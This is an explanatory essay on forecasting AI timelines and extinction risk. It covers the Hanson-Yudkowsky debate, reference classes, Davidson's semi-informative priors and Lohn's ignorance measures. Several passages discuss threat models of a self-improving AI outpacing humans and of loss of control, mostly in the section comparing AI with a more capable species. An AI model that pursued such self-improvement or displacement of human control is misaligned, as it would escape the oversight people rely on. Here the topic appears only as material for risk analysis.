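Specialists also expect powerful AI to change the economy less than its capabilities might suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median specialist expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median specialist also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more. If these forecasts are right, AI could pass every test people set for it and still change the world slowly.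 AI revenue in 2025, however, was an early sign that commercial effects, at least, can arrive faster than people expect.

The first evidence on harm may come from events much smaller than extinction. The panel's specialists gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and its superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies about a 16% to 18% chance by then. Because the groups gave such similar answers, the event would not show which of them is right about extinction.

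## Whether base rates mislead about AI without precedent

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI is advancing can still disagree about whether past frequencies help predict where it will lead. This disagreement long predates the forecasting tournaments. In October 2005, Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list about future technology that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He argued that a reference class has to be obvious from the start, as it was for Kahneman's textbook team, because people who already have an answer in mind will choose cases that support it.

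Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this was too strict. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he suggested collecting cases in which someone had predicted an event and said that nothing like it had happened before, then counting how many of the events took place. He had no such count, but argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

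### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued this question at length in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would be almost unprecedented in its impact and risk, and that it would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it went from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

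Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and used its tools to improve its tools. Hanson thought that if any small group could pull away from everyone else by improving itself, this one should have. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community. He added that farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life did, mainly because information now leaks between competitors.

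Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about AI. When every part of a problem is precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, people can calculate an outcome nobody has seen. When a problem resembles many earlier ones, the base rate predicts better than a detailed plan. He thought neither method works for something new with different causes behind it. There, forecasters can do no better than a "weak inside view", reasoning about the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, which had held for decades with human engineers doing the work. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, he expected progress to speed up, though he would not say by how much.

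He also contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One is to note that everyone else who drank it died, and the other is to work out from chemistry that the poison will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. The second method would work even for the first person ever to drink hemlock, because the molecules behave as they do elsewhere. This is a good defence of causal reasoning, but such reasoning depends on knowing the parts well, as chemists did after observing many molecules. In 2008 nobody had observed an AI that made plans and sought power.

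Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades on many kinds of systems, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas of his own that few other people had used. Yudkowsky answered that calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" nearly settles the argument in advance.

AI has since followed neither forecast closely. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand. Developers instead trained large models on data. Several rival companies have reached similar abilities within months of one another, which fits Hanson's point about leaks. But progress has been much faster than most veteran AI researchers expected in 2008, and Hanson had accepted their opinion. This evidence doesn't settle whether a later system could pull far ahead, because people still direct the research that improves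 AI.

### An outside view with an extreme answer

Hanson did not use past frequencies to argue that little would change. He treated history as a series of eras, each with its own steady rate of growth, and looked at how much faster each era was than the one before. Yudkowsky quotes these figures:

| Era | Began | Time to double | Speed-up on the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
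| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | 57 times, using 15 years |

Dividing 15 years by the three speed-ups gives doubling times for the economy of three weeks to three months. Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month. His post *Testing My Growth Model* suggests that the change will come within a century or so and take no more than five years. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100. Both forecasts are based on past growth, but Hanson used the jumps between eras, while the superforecasters apparently used growth within the present era.

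Three jumps are a very small sample, as Hanson recognized. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* warns that the eras become more speculative the further back they go. In the debate, Hanson gave a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue.

### Homework and "reference class tennis"

Yudkowsky's fullest criticism came in 2010, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the experiments that support the outside view. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but finished one day early, which they said was usual for them.

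The students would have done better to go by their own records. Yudkowsky explained that this was because their earlier essays resembled the new one as closely as they resembled each other. The invention of AI doesn't resemble the origin of farming that closely. He concluded that the experiments don't justify naming a distant comparison, calling it the outside view and refusing to hear further arguments.

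Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for arguments over which past cases to compare AI with. Another LessWrong contributor had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in a coming new world, which the contributor said had never come true. Hanson grouped AI with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said he could group it with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, when anyone expecting business as usual would have been wrong. People will say afterwards that whichever class gave the correct prediction was the right one, but this doesn't help them choose a class beforehand.

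Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent years on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views differed in degree. In his account, outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use deeper features and longer chains of inference. Being wary of long chains is a judgment about evidence that the other side can still try to overturn.

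Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to predict what meeting aliens would be like. Hanson thought the obvious basis was the record of past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why not extrapolate a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict very peaceful aliens.

Yudkowsky was right that studies of homework and shopping don't show that crude comparisons work for unprecedented events, but they don't show that causal reasoning works any better there either. In 2008 he tried and failed to think of a historical case in which a trend and a weak inside view gave opposite predictions. The Millennium Prize forecasts are a partial test, and both methods did badly.

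### What people mean by "outside view"

Kokotajlo, whose 2019 review had recommended the outside view, came to think that the phrase was doing harm. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he lists methods that people had described to him as taking the outside view:

- counting similar cases
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting for a suspected bias
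- deferring to a large group of people
- distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction
- starting from a low probability that rests on intuition

He estimates that only about a fifth of the uses he heard involved a reference class. A model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy appears both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view.

Kokotajlo objects that the experiments support forecasting from reference classes, but people rely on that method's good reputation when they use other methods they also call the "outside view." Someone who says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted similar cases or may just find the idea strange. Kokotajlo thinks each method has its uses, including distrust of strange ideas, and asks only that people name the one they are using. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies,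 which have fewer cases and looser similarities.

By his standard, few of the arguments in the XPT were reference-class forecasts, so tournaments that rewarded counting past cases give little support to the superforecasters' low estimates. The specialists' comparison of AI with a more capable species is only an analogy.

### Four candidate classes

No technology has wiped out humanity, so a base-rate estimate of extinction risk from AI depends on how many technologies one counts. Laplace's rule gives the superforecasters' 0.38% after about 260 technologies without an extinction, and the specialists' 3% after about 30. The whole gap between the groups could therefore come from which technologies each considers comparable to AI.

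The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for comparing AI with earlier technologies in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They liken it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades while people stayed in control. Factories took a long time to benefit from electric motors because owners had to reorganise them first, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. Critics answer that no earlier technology could make plans of its own. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for current systems.

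In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. More horsepower was only part of that change, which also involved farming, transport, law, finance and the growth of cities. They expect very capable AI to be one of many changes too, so their comparison suggests a large transformation that requires much more than software. Hanson uses the same event to predict an economy that doubles every month.

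The reference class contains very few cases, and in none of them could the new machines make decisions. It is also less reassuring for people on the losing side, since Hanson himself describes farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farmers.

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration who worried about AI often cited species that died out after humans arrived. This comparison gives the highest estimates of risk, but it points more towards loss of control than towards extinction. Chimpanzees, for example, are still here, but their survival now depends on what people decide. The comparison also has only one clear case, because only one species has taken over the whole planet. Sceptics add that natural selection shaped animals to survive and reproduce, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can discard one that behaves badly. The comparison works only if greater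 capability leads to displacement wherever the capability came from, which the two sides dispute.

People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Under Laplace's rule of succession, fifty failures would give the next prediction about a 2% chance of being right, and a thousand would give it 0.1%. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so the record would show no successes however dangerous the world was. It would show some if it included warnings of smaller disasters, since scientists had warned of a new pandemic for years before COVID-19. Most prophecies of doom also had no mechanism that a critic could check. Their long record of failure is a good reason to be suspicious of a new prediction, but it can't replace examining the argument.

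Forecasters can also divide their confidence among reference classes, much as they can weigh an argument against a base rate. Suppose the class of ordinary technologies implies a 0.1% risk of extinction and the class of displacements by a more capable species implies 30%. A forecaster who gives the second class a weight of 1% would forecast 0.4%, and one who gives it 10% would forecast 3.1%. These forecasts are close to the medians of the XPT's two groups, although both forecasters would be using only reference classes.

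### Putting a base rate on something new

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (2021), is a careful attempt to apply a base rate to an unprecedented development, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His method ignores how AI works and estimates when AGI will arrive using only how long people have been trying to build it, how hard they have tried, and the fact that they have not succeeded.

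Laplace's rule handles this badly. It would have told the founders of the field in 1956 that they had a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaces the 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, called the first-trial probability and written 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number *v* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred years of failure reduce the yearly chance to 1/200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 when *v* is 10. Davidson mostly sets *v* to 1. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

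For a worked example, take a first-trial probability of 1/300 and count each year from 1956 as one trial, which makes 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. For the 16 years to 2036, the chances of failure are 363/364, 364/365 and so on up to 378/379. Most of the terms cancel when multiplied, leaving 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%. When *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is always

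P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Here that is 16/379. The first-trial probability matters more than any other input:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

Davidson chose 1/300 after looking at four reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build, such as those behind major advances in medicine and transport. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, and he adjusted for the failed fields that this list leaves out. Another was notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. The other two were past inventions that transformed work, and technologies that scientists are trying to build now. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person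 could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. His method doesn't solve the reference class problem, but anyone can see where it enters the calculation and try a different number.

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system.

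| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(All figures are for AGI by 2036.)

Counting trials by computing power gives the highest probabilities partly because computing power was growing so fast. Davidson assumed that its price would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that spending on the largest training run would rise from $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. These assumptions add roughly 770 to 1,470 trials to the 4,100 or so between 1956 and 2020. In his central estimate, he also gave weight to the possibility that AGI was out of reach until computers became about as powerful as a brain, in which case most of the earlier failures don't count. Overall, he put the chance of AGI at about 8% by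 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and at about 20% by 2100.

Davidson's semi-informative priors method sets the first-trial probability from the chance of success over decades, so its result hardly changes if a trial is a month instead of a year. A reader commenting under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's plain guide to the method, therefore went too far in calling it "useless" because research has no clear first trial. A more serious problem is that the method leaves out all evidence of progress. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version will count six more failures, and its probability of AGI by 2036 will fall from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%, even though in those six years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures. Davidson warned in 2021 that the method's near-term figures were probably too high, because the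 systems of the time were far from AGI, but the same omission probably makes them too low now.

Davidson intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust, and it works well as one. It also shows that forecasters can give an unprecedented event a base rate above zero. But it covers only the timing of AGI. A similar estimate for extinction would need its own first-trial probability, and the four classes above give very different ones.

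### Giving no number

Some critics think neither group's probabilities are worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments can't act on every speculative danger and don't worry much about alien invasion. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts and physics. AI has no such record or theory, which leaves only personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think attaching a number makes speculation look like measurement. The 84-fold gap on biological extinction and the wide swings in the public's answers when the institute reworded its questions give their view some support.

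The usual reply is that governments have to decide something, and doing nothing treats the risk as negligible. A rough estimate can be enough for that decision. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth. It would prevent about three million expected deaths at roughly $3,300 each using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or 24 million at about $400 each using the specialists' 3%. Rich countries routinely spend far more than that to prevent a death, so both estimates support the measure. The eightfold gap would matter for a much more expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI development.

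This reply only partly resolves the difficulty, because the "tenth" is also a guess. Some measures could increase the danger, for instance by leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. But critics who think the risk is unknowable can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes keeping numerical estimates but giving more than one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. The "belief" in a star is 1/6, because only one side is certain to have one, and its "plausibility" is 4/6, because up to four sides could. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures ignorance. If you could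 see all six sides, all three numbers would be the same.

For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

Expert B's probability is 25% because a quarter of the little evidence available is in favor. By Lohn's measures, B has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

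These numbers happen to match the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Two people with the same evidence could give those answers if one reported certainty and the other likelihood. Lohn thinks imprecise wording explains some of the disagreement about AI. It probably explains little of the disagreement in that study, because the participants were mostly practised forecasters who spent weeks questioning one another and also disagreed about particular events. It may explain more in quick surveys of researchers.

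Lohn's approach gives a more accurate picture of what people know than a single figure does, but it is less useful for making decisions. A government told that the risk lies somewhere between 0.1% and 99.7% still has to choose how cautious to be.

### Who changed their mind in 2026

The clearest change in 2026 has been in views about timing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 in a 2025 episode of the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In the November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly citing how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. The same progress helped change de Neufville's mind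 about AI forecasters.

In Kokotajlo's terms, Patel's argument is an analogy from one field to another. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas testing an idea may take an expensive experiment in AI research or a trial lasting years in medicine. Still, many sceptics were wrong about mathematics.

In a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself to the point of surpassing every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. That median is still ten years later than Patel's 2030, but much sooner than the 30 years in the title of the 2025 interview. The title and the forecast may refer to slightly different milestones, but Erdil seems to have moved in the same direction as Patel, while still holding that transforming an economy takes more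 than intelligence.

Patel and Erdil's disagreement should be easier to resolve than the one about extinction, because Patel's forecast about AI researchers can be checked in about two years.
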